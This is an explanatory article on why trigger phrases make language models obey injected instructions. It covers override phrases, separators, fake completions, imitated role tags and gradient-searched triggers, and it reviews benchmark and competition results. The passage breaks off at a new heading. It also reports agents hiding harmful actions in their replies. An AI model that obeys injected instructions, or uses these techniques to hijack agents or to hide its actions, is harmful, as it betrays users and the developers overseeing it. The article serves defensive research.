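# Why trigger phrases make language models obey injected instructions, and how defenders respond

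## Injected instructions and trigger phrases

Prompt injection is an attack on software built around a large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, which writes by repeatedly predicting what text comes next. The attacker puts an instruction into material that the model should treat only as data, such as a web page or an email, and the model follows it. The injected instruction is called the payload. Attackers usually surround it with a trigger, which is extra wording meant to make the model more likely to carry out the payload. A trigger can be a plain command to drop the earlier task or a string of odd characters found by a search program. Researchers study why triggers work and how to defend against them.

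How much an attacker gains depends on what the software does with the model's output. If the software is a chatbot that only answers questions, the attacker gets a wrong or silly answer. An agent is a language model that can use tools, for example to browse, send messages or run code, so a successful payload makes it take an action. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) lists a leaked record, a deleted row and a money transfer among the possible results. For that reason, it classes injection into agents as a problem of authorisation (who may order what) more than of bad content.

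### A poem instead of a summary

A user might ask an assistant to summarise a web page about lighthouses, unaware that the page's author has added a sentence in white text on a white background telling any AI system to write a poem about the sea instead. A harmful instruction could be hidden the same way. Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023), in *Not what you've signed up for*, tested this kind of injection on the Bing Chat sidebar in Microsoft's Edge browser, which could read whatever page the user had open. Instructions on the page affected the model even when the user couldn't see them.

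The software first fetches the page and converts it to text. It then fills in a prompt template, a stock form with the developer's instructions already written and gaps for outside material. Pasquini, Strohmeier and Troncoso (2024), in *Neural Exec*, call the fixed parts instruction segments and the filled gaps data segments. Before filling the template, the software often cuts a long document into chunks and keeps only the few that best match the user's question, so a payload in any other chunk never reaches the model. Finally, the software splits the completed prompt into tokens, which are the smallest units the model processes and can be words, word fragments or punctuation marks. The model receives the developer's instructions, the user's request and the lighthouse page, including the poem sentence, as one sequence.

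Chat software also adds role tags to this sequence, which mark text as coming from the system (the developer's standing instructions), the user, the model or a tool. The lighthouse page would normally sit under a tool tag. But the tags are tokens like the rest, and no mechanism in the model blocks instructions that appear under the wrong tag. Any protection the tags give comes from training, including training in an instruction hierarchy, which ranks sources by authority. Some applications also paste the page into the user's turn, which labels the attacker's sentence as the user's.

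Pasquini and colleagues attribute the vulnerability to the model's lack of a predefined method for telling instructions from data. The model must work out from meaning and context which of the two a passage is. An injected sentence that asks for a poem looks like an instruction because it is one, and the only problem is that it was written by someone who should not be instructing the model.

Untrusted text is any part of the input that an outsider could have written. Narisetty and colleagues include retrieved documents, tool results, files, emails, the earlier outputs of other agents and an agent's stored memory. They treat what the user types as trustworthy, but caution that a user can paste in something an attacker wrote. Greshake and colleagues describe an exploit that slipped a malicious prompt into text people copied from the attacker's website.

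An injection is direct when the payload arrives in the user's own turn, and indirect when it arrives in content that the model takes in while working, as with the poem. In a direct injection, the attacker is usually the person typing, and the developer loses control of the application. Indirect injection lets an attacker who has never used the application reach other people through it.

### How a few points of score change the reply

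No payload works every time, so success is best written as a conditional probability:

P(model carries out payload | task, surrounding text, trigger, payload)

The bar means "given". All four items to its right can change the probability. For example, a payload that fails when the task is translation may succeed when the task is summary, and a payload that fails in a long page may succeed in a short one. The attack success rate, the share of attempts in which the model carries out the payload, estimates this probability. The trigger effect is the difference between the probability with the trigger and the probability without it, all else equal.

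Pasquini and colleagues also define what a perfect trigger would do. If G stands for the model's reply, then for every payload and every prompt around it

G(prompt containing trigger and payload) ≡ G(payload alone)

With such a trigger, the lighthouse page, the user's request and the developer's instructions would not affect the reply, which would be the same as if someone had simply asked the model for a poem. Real triggers fall short of this to varying degrees.

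To see how wording can move the probability at all, one has to look at how the model picks a token. At each step it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary. A standard formula called softmax turns the scores into probabilities: it raises the number e (about 2.718) to the power of each score and divides by the sum of the results. Imagine, with invented numbers, that only two tokens are in play at the start of the reply. "The" would open a summary and has a score of 4.0. "Waves" would open the poem and has a score of 2.0. Then

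P("Waves") = e^2.0 / (e^2.0 + e^4.0) = 7.4 / (7.4 + 54.6) ≈ 12%

Now the attacker adds a trigger that lifts the score of "Waves" by 2.5, to 4.5, and leaves "The" where it was:

P("Waves") = e^4.5 / (e^4.5 + e^4.0) = 90.0 / (90.0 + 54.6) ≈ 62%

A lift of 2.5 always multiplies the odds by about 12, but the change in probability depends on the starting point. If "Waves" had started 8 points behind, the same lift would have raised its probability from about 0.03% to 0.4%. So the same trigger can look powerful in one setting and useless in another, and an effect measured with one payload in one page may not carry over to the next.

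How the software chooses from these probabilities also matters. Under greedy decoding, which Pasquini and colleagues use unless they state otherwise, the model always outputs the most probable token, so the poem never appears at 12% and always appears at 62%. Many applications sample instead, so a token with a 12% chance comes up about one time in eight. If ten users ask for a summary of the lighthouse page, the chance that at least one of them gets "Waves" is about 72%, even with no trigger. *Ignore Previous Prompt* (Perez and Ribeiro, 2022), an early study of attacks on OpenAI's GPT-3 model, warned of "long-tail risks" because attackers with little skill could exploit this sort of randomness with simple handwritten attacks.

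The first tokens weigh most because every later one is conditioned on them. The probability of a whole reply is a product,

P(reply | prompt) = P(token 1 | prompt) × P(token 2 | prompt, token 1) × P(token 3 | prompt, tokens 1 and 2) × …

and each token the model produces joins the input for the next. Once "Waves" stands at the head of the reply, a second line of verse is a far likelier continuation than a sentence about lighthouse construction. A push of 2.5 points at the fortieth token of a summary would usually do much less, since the thirty-nine tokens before it all make more summary probable.

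The token that determines whether a model follows an injected instruction isn't always the first. If the user requests a summary and the injected instruction calls for a poem, a reply that opens with "Here is a" can still become either one at the fourth token. A reply that starts well can also go on to obey the injection. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang, 2026) reports six replies in which a model explicitly recognised the injected instruction and carried it out anyway, in some cases returning the injected request's output together with a warning about the page.

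Those six replies come from an experiment very similar to the lighthouse example. Khodayari and colleagues took 100 distinct injected prompts from real web pages and had 13 models summarise the pages, each in four formats, for a total of 5,200 runs. They checked every reply by hand. When the software had stripped the page to plain text, the models followed the injected instruction in 3.9% of runs. The rate was 1.1% with the page's HTML markup left in or with a structured snapshot of the rendered page, and 0.2% with the raw server response. Small models given plain text followed the instruction most often, in 8.0% of runs.

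They suggest the likely reason is that the markup contains the evidence of hiding. White-on-white text looks suspicious next to the styling code that makes it white, but without that code it looks like any other sentence on the page. This is an example of the formula's "surrounding text" term. The low figure for raw responses overstates the models' resistance, though, because about a quarter of those runs ended in an error when the input was too long for some models, and so didn't test the payload. The experiment also covers only one task, without tools, and uses payloads in their original wording, which nobody had tuned to beat these models. Its rates are therefore a poor guide to what a determined attacker could achieve.

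### Jailbreaks and backdoors

A jailbreak is an attempt to make a model produce content that its developer trained it to withhold. Greshake and colleagues describe the typical form, in which the user invents a scenario where the chatbot has no restrictions, or asks it to simulate a "developer mode". A trigger in the sense used here doesn't have to involve forbidden content. A model that refused every dangerous request could still obey an injected instruction to write a poem when its user wanted a summary. The survey *AI Safety Landscape for Large Language Models* (2024) distinguishes jailbreaks, which disguise a malicious request as a benign one, from prompt injection, which disguises input as a system-level instruction. In a conversation with the analyst firm RedMonk, the software developer Simon Willison said he thought people often confuse moderation, which stops a model from saying bad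 things, with security, which stops an attacker from making it leak private data or misuse a tool.

In practice the categories overlap. A payload can ask for forbidden content, and Khodayari and colleagues found jailbreak-style language in 43% of the injections they collected. Some writers also call any direct injection a jailbreak. The distinction still matters because training a model to refuse dangerous requests doesn't protect it against a payload that asks for something ordinary, such as forwarding an email.

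The word "trigger" has an older use in research on backdoor attacks, where somebody tampers with a model, typically by planting examples in its training data, so that a chosen phrase later sets off a chosen behaviour. The phrase would have no special effect on an untampered copy of the model. An injection trigger works on a model that nobody has tampered with, by exploiting what ordinary training has taught it about instructions. Greshake and colleagues consider the two attacks conceptually similar but note that injection requires less technical skill and money, and almost no control over the model. A developer who could certify the training data as clean would therefore have dealt only with planted phrases, not with injection triggers.

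### Origin of the term and spread on the web

Preamble's *Declassifying the Responsible Disclosure of the Prompt Injection Attack Vulnerability of GPT-3* (2022) dates the company's private report of the flaw to 3 May 2022. Selvi's *Exploring Prompt Injection Attacks* (2022) credits Jon Cefalu with the first report to OpenAI, in the same month. The flaw became public in September, when Riley Goodside posted examples on Twitter. He asked GPT-3 to translate a text into French, and the text contained an order to ignore the directions and print a taunt. GPT-3 printed the taunt, and did so again after Goodside added a warning to the prompt that the text might contain tricks.

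A day later Willison (2022), in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*, proposed the name "prompt injection". He took it from SQL injection, an old attack on databases in which a visitor types part of a database command into a field such as a username, and poorly written software inserts it into its own command. Programmers fixed this by sending the command and the user's input separately. Willison hoped at first for a similar fix in language models, but by April 2023 he had added a note calling it extremely difficult, if not impossible, on their current architecture. Narisetty and colleagues explain that the SQL fix does not transfer because natural language, unlike SQL, has no grammar by which a parser can tell code from data.

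Perez and Ribeiro followed in November 2022 with a formal study of two kinds of attack: goal hijacking, which replaces the application's task, and prompt leaking, which extracts the developer's hidden instructions. Until then, researchers had mostly assumed that the attacker was the user. Greshake and colleagues dropped that assumption in February 2023 and introduced the term indirect prompt injection.

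Injected instructions are now a regular but rare feature of the public web. For its 2026 study *AI threats in the wild*, Google searched Common Crawl, a public archive that takes monthly snapshots of 2 to 3 billion pages. It found mainly pranks, search-ranking tricks and attempts to keep AI systems away. The malicious cases showed little sophistication, but detections of them rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. Google gave no overall rate, but Khodayari and colleagues searched about half of the October 2025 snapshot and confirmed injections on 9,676 pages among 1.2 billion addresses, or roughly 8 in a million. That is a lower bound, since they searched for known English phrasings and would have missed anything disguised or new. Of all the injections they collected from Common Crawl and two other sources, 99% tried to replace the model's current task outright, mostly with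 wording that had circulated since 2022.

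## Handwritten triggers and how their effect is measured

To measure a trigger's effect, a tester runs the same attack with and without it and changes nothing else. In the lighthouse example, the user's request for a summary, the page and the injected instruction to write a poem would all stay the same. If the model writes the poem in 5% of runs without the trigger and 35% with it, the trigger effect is 30 percentage points.

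The change can also be put in terms of odds, which are the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it doesn't:

odds without the trigger = 0.05 / 0.95 ≈ 0.053

odds with the trigger = 0.35 / 0.65 ≈ 0.538

odds ratio = 0.538 / 0.053 ≈ 10

If a single token decided between summary and poem, a trigger could raise the odds of the poem tenfold by raising the poem token's score by about 2.3. The same tenfold rise would increase a payload's success rate from 50% to 91%, a gain of 41 points, or from 0.1% to 1%, a gain of less than one point. Reporting only the gain in points can therefore make a trigger look weak if it is tested with a payload that almost never works, while reporting only the odds ratio can make a rise from 0.1% to 1% sound alarming. Reporting the success rates with and without the trigger avoids both problems, because readers can calculate either measure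 from them.

The number of runs also matters. With 100 runs on each side, the 95% confidence interval around the 30-point rise would be about 20 to 40 points, and with 20 it would widen to about 7 to 53. Some published tests are this small. *Depth-Dependent Indirect Prompt Injection in Tool-Calling ReAct Agents* (2026), for example, uses the same 20 scenarios in all four of its studies. Suppose, with invented numbers, that payloads worded as if they came from an authority succeeded in 10 of 20 scenarios and neutrally worded ones in 4. If the wording made no difference, a gap at least that large would still occur about 10% of the time, according to Fisher's exact test, a standard method for small counts. That is above the customary 5% limit, so the tester couldn't rule out chance.

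The wording of the user's request also has to stay fixed, because a tester who reworded both the request and the trigger couldn't tell which had changed the result. *Beyond the Payload* (2026) analysed 1,917 runs of coding agents working on repositories that an attacker had tampered with. When the user made the request tersely and indirectly, the odds of a successful attack were 29% lower than with the baseline wording (95% confidence interval 2% to 49% lower). Typing errors in the request made no clear difference.

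### What distorts the figure

Injection success rates for the same model vary widely between tests. In *PIArena*, Geng, Yin and colleagues (2026) hid instructions in passages that a model had to answer questions about, and OpenAI's GPT-5 followed them 70% of the time. In *It's a TRAP! Task-Redirecting Agent Persuasion Benchmark for Web Agents*, Korgul, Yang and colleagues (2025) planted instructions on copies of popular websites, and GPT-5 clicked the attacker's button or link in 13% of runs. In *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) report on a public competition in which GPT-5 took the harmful action in 1% to 3% of attempts. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue that many claims about which attack is stronger or which system is safer rest on comparing rates that don't measure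 the same thing. Their main example is jailbreaks, but the argument applies equally to prompt injection.

Payloads differ in difficulty. Liu, Jia and colleagues (2023), in *Formalizing and Benchmarking Prompt Injection Attacks and Defenses*, gave ten models seven ordinary language tasks and injected further tasks of the same seven types. On a scale from 0 to 1, the models averaged 0.89 when the injected task was to judge the sentiment of a sentence and 0.34 when it was to summarise a text. Part of this gap comes from the scoring rather than from obedience. The scoring compares a summary's words with those of a reference summary, and GPT-4 got only 0.41 when asked for the summaries directly. Liu and colleagues therefore also compared each reply with what the same model wrote when it received the injected task alone. On that measure, the averages were 0.90 for sentiment and 0.67 for summaries.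 A trigger may add little to an easy payload that already succeeds often without one, and it won't help with a task the model can't do.

An injection's position can matter more than its wording. On a copy of LinkedIn, Korgul and colleagues tried injections in several places that an ordinary user could edit. When the user's request didn't say where to look, injections in the "About" section of a profile succeeded 52% of the time across three open-weight models, while those in a random post in the main feed succeeded 4% of the time. If a tester put the payload with a trigger in the profile and the one without in the feed, the effect of position could easily outweigh the effect of the trigger.

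Testers also disagree about how much the model must do before an attack counts as a success. Korgul and colleagues count a single click, reasoning that an agent on the attacker's site is open to anything the attacker shows it next. *Depth-Dependent Indirect Prompt Injection in Tool-Calling ReAct Agents* counts any action whose details contain the attacker's chosen text. Those actions include web searches, so an agent that only looked the text up would count as compromised. The competition usually required the agent both to take the harmful action and to hide this in its final reply. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro took the action in about 16% of attempts but hid it in only about half of those, for a success rate of 8.5%. A trigger that gets an agent to start a harmful action but not to hide it would have a much higher success rate under the looser rules.

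Another language model often judges whether a reply obeyed the injected instruction. Geng and colleagues checked 100 of their judge's verdicts by hand and found 98% correct. Small errors still matter when success is rare. Suppose a judge marks 2% of failed attacks as successful and makes no other mistakes. The invented rates of 5% and 35% would then become 6.9% and 36.3%. The difference between them would barely change, but the odds ratio would fall from about 10 to under 8. Errors distort the comparison more if they depend on the trigger. For example, a reply might quote the trigger to warn the user, and the judge might mistake the quotation for obedience.

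### What attackers write around a payload

Most handwritten triggers misrepresent the model's situation. The simplest is a separator, which suggests that the untrusted text has ended and something new has begun. It can be just a few line breaks, but more elaborate versions imitate the role tags that chat software uses. *ChatInject* (2025) tested payloads written as an invented conversation, which succeeded 13.8% of the time on average without imitated tags and 45.6% with them. The conversation was the same in both cases, so the rise of about 32 points can be attributed to the tags. The gain was small for xAI's Grok-2, whose chat format has few strong role markers, and larger for Qwen-3 and GLM-4.5, which mark roles explicitly.

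With an override phrase, the attacker declares the user's task cancelled. A fake completion is subtler because it suggests that the model has already finished the task. The lighthouse page might contain a one-line summary of itself, written as if by the model, just before the request for a poem. To write that summary, the attacker must guess what the user will ask for. An attacker who can't guess can use a general notice that the work is complete.

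Other triggers present the payload as coming from someone the model should obey, such as the user, the developer or an administrator. *AttriGuard* (2026) describes two versions that researchers use to test agents. One words the payload as an important message from the user, and the other adds details of the agent's tools to help steer their use. The model can't independently check who wrote either message.

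An attacker can also describe the whole interaction as a game or simulation, so that the harmful action seems to have no real consequences or the injected text seems to be part of the simulation's controls. Attackers often combine these approaches and add threats, rewards or claims of urgency. These triggers are all written in ordinary language, unlike the strings of odd characters that search programs find.

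### Comparisons with and without the trigger

Liu and colleagues made the first systematic comparison of handwritten triggers in 2023 and released the test as a benchmark called Open-Prompt-Injection. Their seven tasks included detecting spam, correcting grammar and summarising news. Each served as both the user's task and the injected one, which gave 49 combinations, and they sampled 100 pairs of examples for each. They always put the payload at the end of the user's data and changed only the wording between the two, so the results isolate the trigger's effect.

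On GPT-4, the plain payload scored 0.62 on average. An override phrase raised this to 0.65, a separator to 0.66 and a fake completion to 0.70, and combining all three raised it to 0.75. The order of the two weakest triggers means little, since it reversed on Google's PaLM 2. On both models, the combination scored highest, followed by the fake completion.

These gains are modest because the triggers had little room to improve the score. GPT-4 averaged about 0.76 when the researchers gave it the injected tasks directly, with no other task. The plain payload had already reached four-fifths of that score, and the combined trigger raised the result almost to 0.76. The setup may have helped the attacker, because the software sent the developer's instruction under the system tag and the tampered data under the user tag. The payload was therefore labeled as coming from a user, whose requests GPT-4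 had learned to follow.

Larger models tended to be easier to attack in that test, with a correlation of 0.63 between size and average score. Liu and colleagues suspected this was because larger models were better at following instructions, including injected ones. The 2026 competition does not support a general rule of this kind. Models that scored higher on a test of scientific knowledge were slightly harder to attack, though the relationship was not statistically significant. The developer's training seemed to matter more than capability.

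Geng and colleagues repeated the basic comparison but replaced the unrelated language tasks with more realistic payloads. These instructed the model to pass on a phishing link, promote a product, or falsely report that the user's access had expired or that a system had failed. A language model wrote each payload to fit the document around it. On Qwen3-4B, a small model with no added defence, plain payloads succeeded 56% of the time across 13 datasets, and the same payloads with the combined trigger from 2023 succeeded 72% of the time. This trigger effect of 16 percentage points roughly doubles the odds of success.

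The average hides large differences between datasets, as this selection shows. The odds ratios are calculated from the published success rates.

| User's task | Plain payload | With combined trigger | Rise in points | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answering questions about a given text (Dolly) | 92% | 95% | 3 | 1.7 |
| Answering questions about a short passage (SQuAD v2) | 86% | 97% | 11 | 5.3 |
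| Answering from retrieved web passages (MS MARCO) | 35% | 77% | 42 | 6.2 |
| Finding the right passage in a long text | 17% | 59% | 42 | 7.0 |
| Answering questions about a research paper (Qasper) | 10% | 28% | 18 | 3.5 |

The 11-point rise in the second row is much smaller than the 42-point rise, but the plain payload had left only 14 points to gain, and the odds rose almost as much as with retrieved web passages. On Dolly, the trigger added very little in either points or odds, so the limited room for gains can't explain all of the variation.

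Plain payloads also worked well against larger models. Geng and colleagues tested ten models on SQuAD v2 without a trigger, and success rates ranged from 31% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 92% for GPT-4o. A payload that fits its surroundings may not need a trigger. But the researchers ran the combined trigger only on the small Qwen model, so these results don't show how much a trigger would have raised the rates.

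### The 2026 public competition

The company Gray Swan AI collected the competition's attacks over three weeks, with sponsorship from the UK's AI Security Institute and several AI developers. The competition's 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models of the 2025 generation. Each of the 41 scenarios gave an agent an ordinary job, such as checking a user's email, and gave participants one place to write text that the agent would read. Eighteen scenarios involved everyday software tools, fifteen involved programming and eight involved operating a computer through its screen.

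Participants succeeded 8,648 times (about 3.2% of attempts). The rate ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Excluding four scenarios from a pilot round, participants found at least one working attack on Claude Opus 4.5 in 13 of 37 scenarios, and on Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37. Agents using everyday tools were easiest to attack (4.8%), followed by those operating a computer (3.1%) and those writing code (2.5%). Dziemian and colleagues built the programming scenarios from real working sessions, and suggest that these scenarios may have looked more like the models' safety training material.

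The conditions favoured the attackers. Participants could read the earlier conversation and knew which action they had to bring about, and the organisers asked developers to switch off any separate filters. But participants couldn't see how the agent reacted and then send it a second message. Dziemian and colleagues treat their rates as an upper bound on how vulnerable the agents are to a single injected message, not as an estimate of how often attacks succeed in ordinary use.

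To compare types of wording, the researchers used language models to sort the attempts into 27 strategies. Invented reasoning, meaning text written to look like the model's own thoughts, had the highest success rate, at 4.3%. Fake separators and markup reached 4.0%, simulations 3.7%, and override phrases and claims of authority 3.4% each. Emotional appeals had the lowest rate, at 1.6%. Most models ran with their reasoning mode switched off, so it is unclear whether invented reasoning would work as well against a model that was reasoning.

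These percentages measure the success of whole attacks, not the effect of the trigger wording, because the organisers didn't test the same payloads without it. An average attempt also used about four strategies, and each success counted towards all of them. The 50 most active participants accounted for about 88% of the activity, so a strategy's rate partly reflects the skill of the people who favoured it and the models they chose to attack. Given these limitations, the spread from 3.4% to 4.3% is too narrow to rank the strategies.

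Some wording worked across many scenarios with only minor changes. Dziemian and colleagues grouped successful attacks with nearly identical text and found five patterns that each spanned at least three scenarios. The largest contained 63 attacks, which described the interaction as a simulation with its own control panel. Together they worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models. Another pattern imitated formal documents that set aside the normal rules, and it worked in eight scenarios on five models. A third used visual formatting to present its instructions as high-priority rules. Of the two patterns with the smallest reach, one assigned the model a fictitious ethical setting and the other hid commands after harmless material such as a job application.

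The grouping used only successful attacks, so it shows how widely a pattern can work but not how often it fails. A pattern's reach also depends on its author's persistence, because someone who tries a text everywhere will find more places where it works than someone who gives up on an equally good one after a few tries. One participant wrote all 63 simulation attacks, and each of the next three patterns also came from a single person.

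The organisers then reran 2,679 successful attacks on all 13 models. The 44 that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded 44% to 81% of the time on the others. Attacks that had beaten Qwen3 VL, one of the weaker models, never succeeded on Claude Opus 4.5. Attacks often failed when rerun on the same model they had originally beaten. A single attempt is therefore weak evidence of an attack's reliability, or of a model's safety against an attacker who can try again.

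### Persuasive wording on websites

TRAP, the benchmark that Korgul and colleagues published in December 2025, varies the wording more systematically. It runs agents on copies of six websites, including Gmail, Amazon and LinkedIn, and gives them 18 ordinary tasks such as finding the details of a calendar event. The researchers built 35 injections by pairing seven principles from the psychology of persuasion with five established ways of manipulating language models. They combined these with the 18 tasks and ran the resulting 630 cases on each of six models. The agents clicked the attacker's button or link in 948 of 3,780 runs, or 25%. GPT-5 did so in 13% of its runs and DeepSeek-R1 in 43%.

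The researchers tested no version without persuasive wording, so the 25% success rate, like the competition's results, is for whole attacks and doesn't isolate the effect of that wording. But each principle appeared in the same number of runs, so the principles can be compared more fairly. Appeals to what other people had done succeeded in about 32% of runs, claims of authority in 24% and appeals to a shared identity in 18%. Among the manipulation methods, a fixed suffix succeeded in 31% of runs and invented reasoning in 30%. Override phrases, the attackers' usual choice on the public web, succeeded in only 15%. These rates are calculated from the published counts. Some of the differences may come from how the researchers alternated between buttons and links, because that choice also had a large effect.

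A matched test on the copy of Gmail confirmed this effect, using the same 35 injections with a button and with a link. With a button, the injections succeeded against Claude Sonnet 3.7 in 46% of cases, compared with 6% with a link, and two other models showed similar gaps. Because the injections were otherwise the same, this part of the attack's success does not depend on persuasion.

A second matched test did isolate the effect of wording. Korgul and colleagues changed at most a fifth of each injection so that it mentioned the user's task, for example by replacing a general phrase about viewing content with one about viewing the event. The average success rate rose from 3.3% to 18.6% on a calendar task and from 6.7% to 16.7% on a food-delivery task. But GPT-5 never clicked in the food-delivery test, with or without the change, and DeepSeek-R1 clicked slightly less often after it. They caution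 against generalising from only two tasks.

Attacks also transferred unevenly between models. Of the 80 cases that worked on GPT-5, 89% also worked on DeepSeek-R1, but only 26% of the cases that worked on DeepSeek-R1 also worked on GPT-5. Korgul and colleagues conclude that an attacker can develop injections against the strongest model and expect them to work on weaker ones.

Much of this imbalance comes from the difference in the models' totals. About 71 cases worked on both models, which is a large share of GPT-5's 80 but a small share of DeepSeek-R1's 273. If success on one model were unrelated to success on the other, only about 35 cases would have worked on both, so the models evidently share some weaknesses. Those weaknesses may lie more in the page design than in the wording, since 77 of GPT-5's 80 clicks were on buttons.

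## Triggers found by automatic search

An attacker with a copy of the model can have a program search for a trigger instead of guessing by hand which wording will work. The model computes how probable any reply is after a given prompt, so the program can change the trigger, check whether the attacker's preferred reply has become more probable, and keep the change if it has. The resulting trigger is often gibberish because the program doesn't check whether the text is readable.

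The program can't try every possible trigger, because a vocabulary of 30,000 tokens allows about 6 × 10^44 triggers of ten tokens. It needs a score that measures partial progress and a way to pick out promising changes without much computation.

### The search objective

The perfect trigger that Pasquini and colleagues defined makes the model reply to the whole prompt exactly as it would to the payload alone. As a target for a search, that definition is too strict. Almost every early guess fails it, and the program couldn't tell a near miss from a hopeless one. For the search itself they therefore used a probability. If G(a) is the reply the model gives to payload a alone, the program looks for the trigger T that maximises

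average over payloads a and prompts p of P(G(a) | p containing T and a)

In the lighthouse example, the program would first ask the model for a poem about the sea and store the answer. It would then search for a trigger that makes this poem as probable as possible when the user asks for a summary and the request for the poem is inside the web page. Nobody has to write the target reply, so the method can use any payload the model can carry out.

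In practice the program adds the logarithms of the probabilities, which is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities and heavily penalises a trigger that fails in any one prompt. Suppose, with invented numbers, that trigger A gives the wanted reply a probability of 95% in one prompt, 60% in another and 1% in a third, while trigger B gives it 45% in all three. A has the higher average, 52% against 45%, but B has the higher product, 0.091 against 0.006. Pasquini and colleagues also gave the first tokens of the reply more weight than the later ones, and found that this produced better triggers.

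The program uses gradients to choose which tokens to change. A model represents each token as a long list of numbers, and the gradient measures how fast the score would rise or fall if each of those numbers changed slightly. An attacker can only swap one token for another, so the program uses the gradient to roughly estimate the effect of each swap, assuming the score changes at a constant rate between the two tokens. That assumption is often wrong over such a large jump, so the program uses the estimates only to draw up a shortlist. It then runs the model on the shortlisted triggers, keeps the best and starts again. This search requires the model's internal weights, which are public only for open-weight models.

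Averaging lets the trigger work with payloads that weren't used in the search. A token that helps only with poems raises the score for one payload and does little for a translation or a piece of code, so it tends to lose to a token that helps a bit with all of them. In all the sampled situations, an instruction sits inside material the model should only read, so the search favors text that changes how the model treats whatever is next to it. A model trained on many examples can handle a new one for the same reason, and the same limit applies. The trigger isn't guaranteed to work on prompts unlike the sample, or on a model that wasn't used in the search.

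*Manipulating LLM Web Agents with Indirect Prompt Injection Attack* (2025) applies automatic trigger search to web-browsing agents. The search software it builds on could fit a trigger to only one prompt, which is of little use to an attacker who controls one spot on a page and doesn't know what else the agent will read. The modified version fits the trigger to many web pages by averaging over them.

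### From classifiers to chat models

The method predates prompt injection. Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP*, searched for short token sequences that would cause a chosen prediction when added to any input from a dataset. Most of their targets were classifiers, which can only pick a label. Adding three words to the start of positive film reviews cut one model's accuracy on them from 86.2% to 29.1%. On a test of whether one sentence follows from another, adding a single word could cut accuracy on the cases where it does follow from about 90% to below 1%.

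These triggers had no payload, because the models didn't follow instructions. The closest equivalent was in the reading comprehension test, where the researchers chose a false answer in advance and searched for tokens to put around it. In an early measurement of a trigger's effect, they also inserted the false answer by itself, and it succeeded much less often.

Wallace and colleagues also reported the first transfer of triggers between models. They built the sentence-comparison triggers on two models and tried them on a third, which lost about as much accuracy on the "yes" cases as the other two. Many of the trigger words matched known biases in the dataset that all three models had learned from. The triggers may therefore have transferred because the models shared training data, which is also a possible explanation for transfer between chat models.

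The gradient isn't always essential. *Universal Adversarial Triggers* (Arockiaraj, Feng and colleagues, 2026) repeated the film-review attack and cut accuracy on positive reviews from 91% to 9%. Choosing the best of a set of random word sequences cut it to 11%. This was an easy case, though, because the search could use plainly negative words, which Wallace and colleagues had excluded.

Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023) brought gradient search to chat models in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, with the aim of jailbreaking them. They searched for a suffix that would make a model begin its reply to a forbidden request by agreeing, on the theory that a model that has begun to agree will usually continue. Their main technical change was to consider swaps at every position in the suffix at each step, instead of at one position fixed in advance, as an earlier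 method had done. In a test that required the model to output an exact harmful string, this raised the success rate from 25% to 88% on Vicuna, an open chat model.

More surprisingly, Zou and colleagues reported that suffixes built on a few small open models also worked on models whose internals they could not access. The suffixes succeeded up to 84% of the time on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and 66% on Google's PaLM 2, but only 2.1% on Claude. They suggested that OpenAI's models were more vulnerable because Vicuna, one of the open models, had been trained on ChatGPT's outputs.

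### Neural Exec

Pasquini and colleagues adapted this search to prompt injection in 2024 and called the resulting triggers Neural Execs. They assumed the attacker has a copy of the model but doesn't know the user's task or how the application builds its prompt, so they tested a wide range of both payloads and prompts. They drew payloads from a collection of about 50,000 instructions, while earlier injection studies had used two to five. They inserted these payloads into prompts assembled from about a million possible combinations, covering translation, summarization, question answering and coding tasks.

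Automatic search produced a trigger for each of four open models (Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B, Mixtral-8x7B and OpenChat 3.5). The test compared these triggers with 12 handwritten ones, using 100 pairs of prompts and payloads that were not used in the search. The automatically found triggers succeeded 91% of the time on average, and on every model they succeeded at least twice as often as the best handwritten trigger. The largest improvement was 500%, on OpenChat, which had resisted the handwritten triggers best.

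The 91% includes replies in which the model did both the user's task and the attacker's. The comparison is with other triggers rather than the bare payload, so it measures how much better triggers found by search work than handwritten ones, not how much a trigger adds to the payload. The models are small and date from 2023 and 2024.

A trigger must also survive chunking, since many applications split long documents into pieces. When Pasquini and colleagues simulated this at a common chunk size, trigger and payload arrived intact in about 80% of runs. Handwritten triggers did worse, largely because they contain line breaks, where chunking software tends to split text. Chunking therefore gives applications some accidental protection against older triggers, but much less against those designed to survive it.

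### What the found triggers have in common

Some elements recur in these random-looking triggers. Many contain code symbols that close a comment or bracket, usually near the start, and symbols that open a new one at the end. Pasquini and colleagues interpret the closing symbols as a compressed version of the handwritten override phrase, marking whatever came before as finished. Language models learn from a mix of prose and code, so a symbol that ends a block of code may carry some of the same meaning in the middle of an English paragraph.

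The triggers' other recurring element was near-copies of role tags. The researchers had barred the program from using the exact tags because they expected applications to strip them from untrusted text. The program found misspelled and truncated versions instead, and often placed them next to the payload. If a model's format marks the start of an instruction with a particular tag, the triggers for that model contained something resembling it. A filter that removes only the exact tags would leave the near-copies in place.

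Some experimental evidence supports this interpretation of the strings the program produced. Pasquini and colleagues used the recurring elements to write a new trigger by hand, leaving out anything that resembled a tag. It beat the older handwritten triggers on every model they tried, and it succeeded about five times as often on GPT-4, which they could query but not inspect. A version with an imitated tag did about as well as the searched triggers on the two models that use that tag. The recurring elements therefore seem to account for much of the effect, at least on those two models, and the rest of the gibberish for little.

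Lists of banned phrases don't work against these triggers because there are too many triggers to list. In one case, two searches against the same model, differing only in their random starting point, produced triggers that worked equally well but shared just 5% of their tokens. Blocking one would not have stopped the other, and an attacker can always run the search again. Handwritten triggers are easier to list because people copy them from one another. For triggers found by search, Pasquini and colleagues suggest looking for recurring elements, such as stray fragments of code in ordinary prose, though this helps less when the document is itself code.

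### Which triggers carry over, and to what

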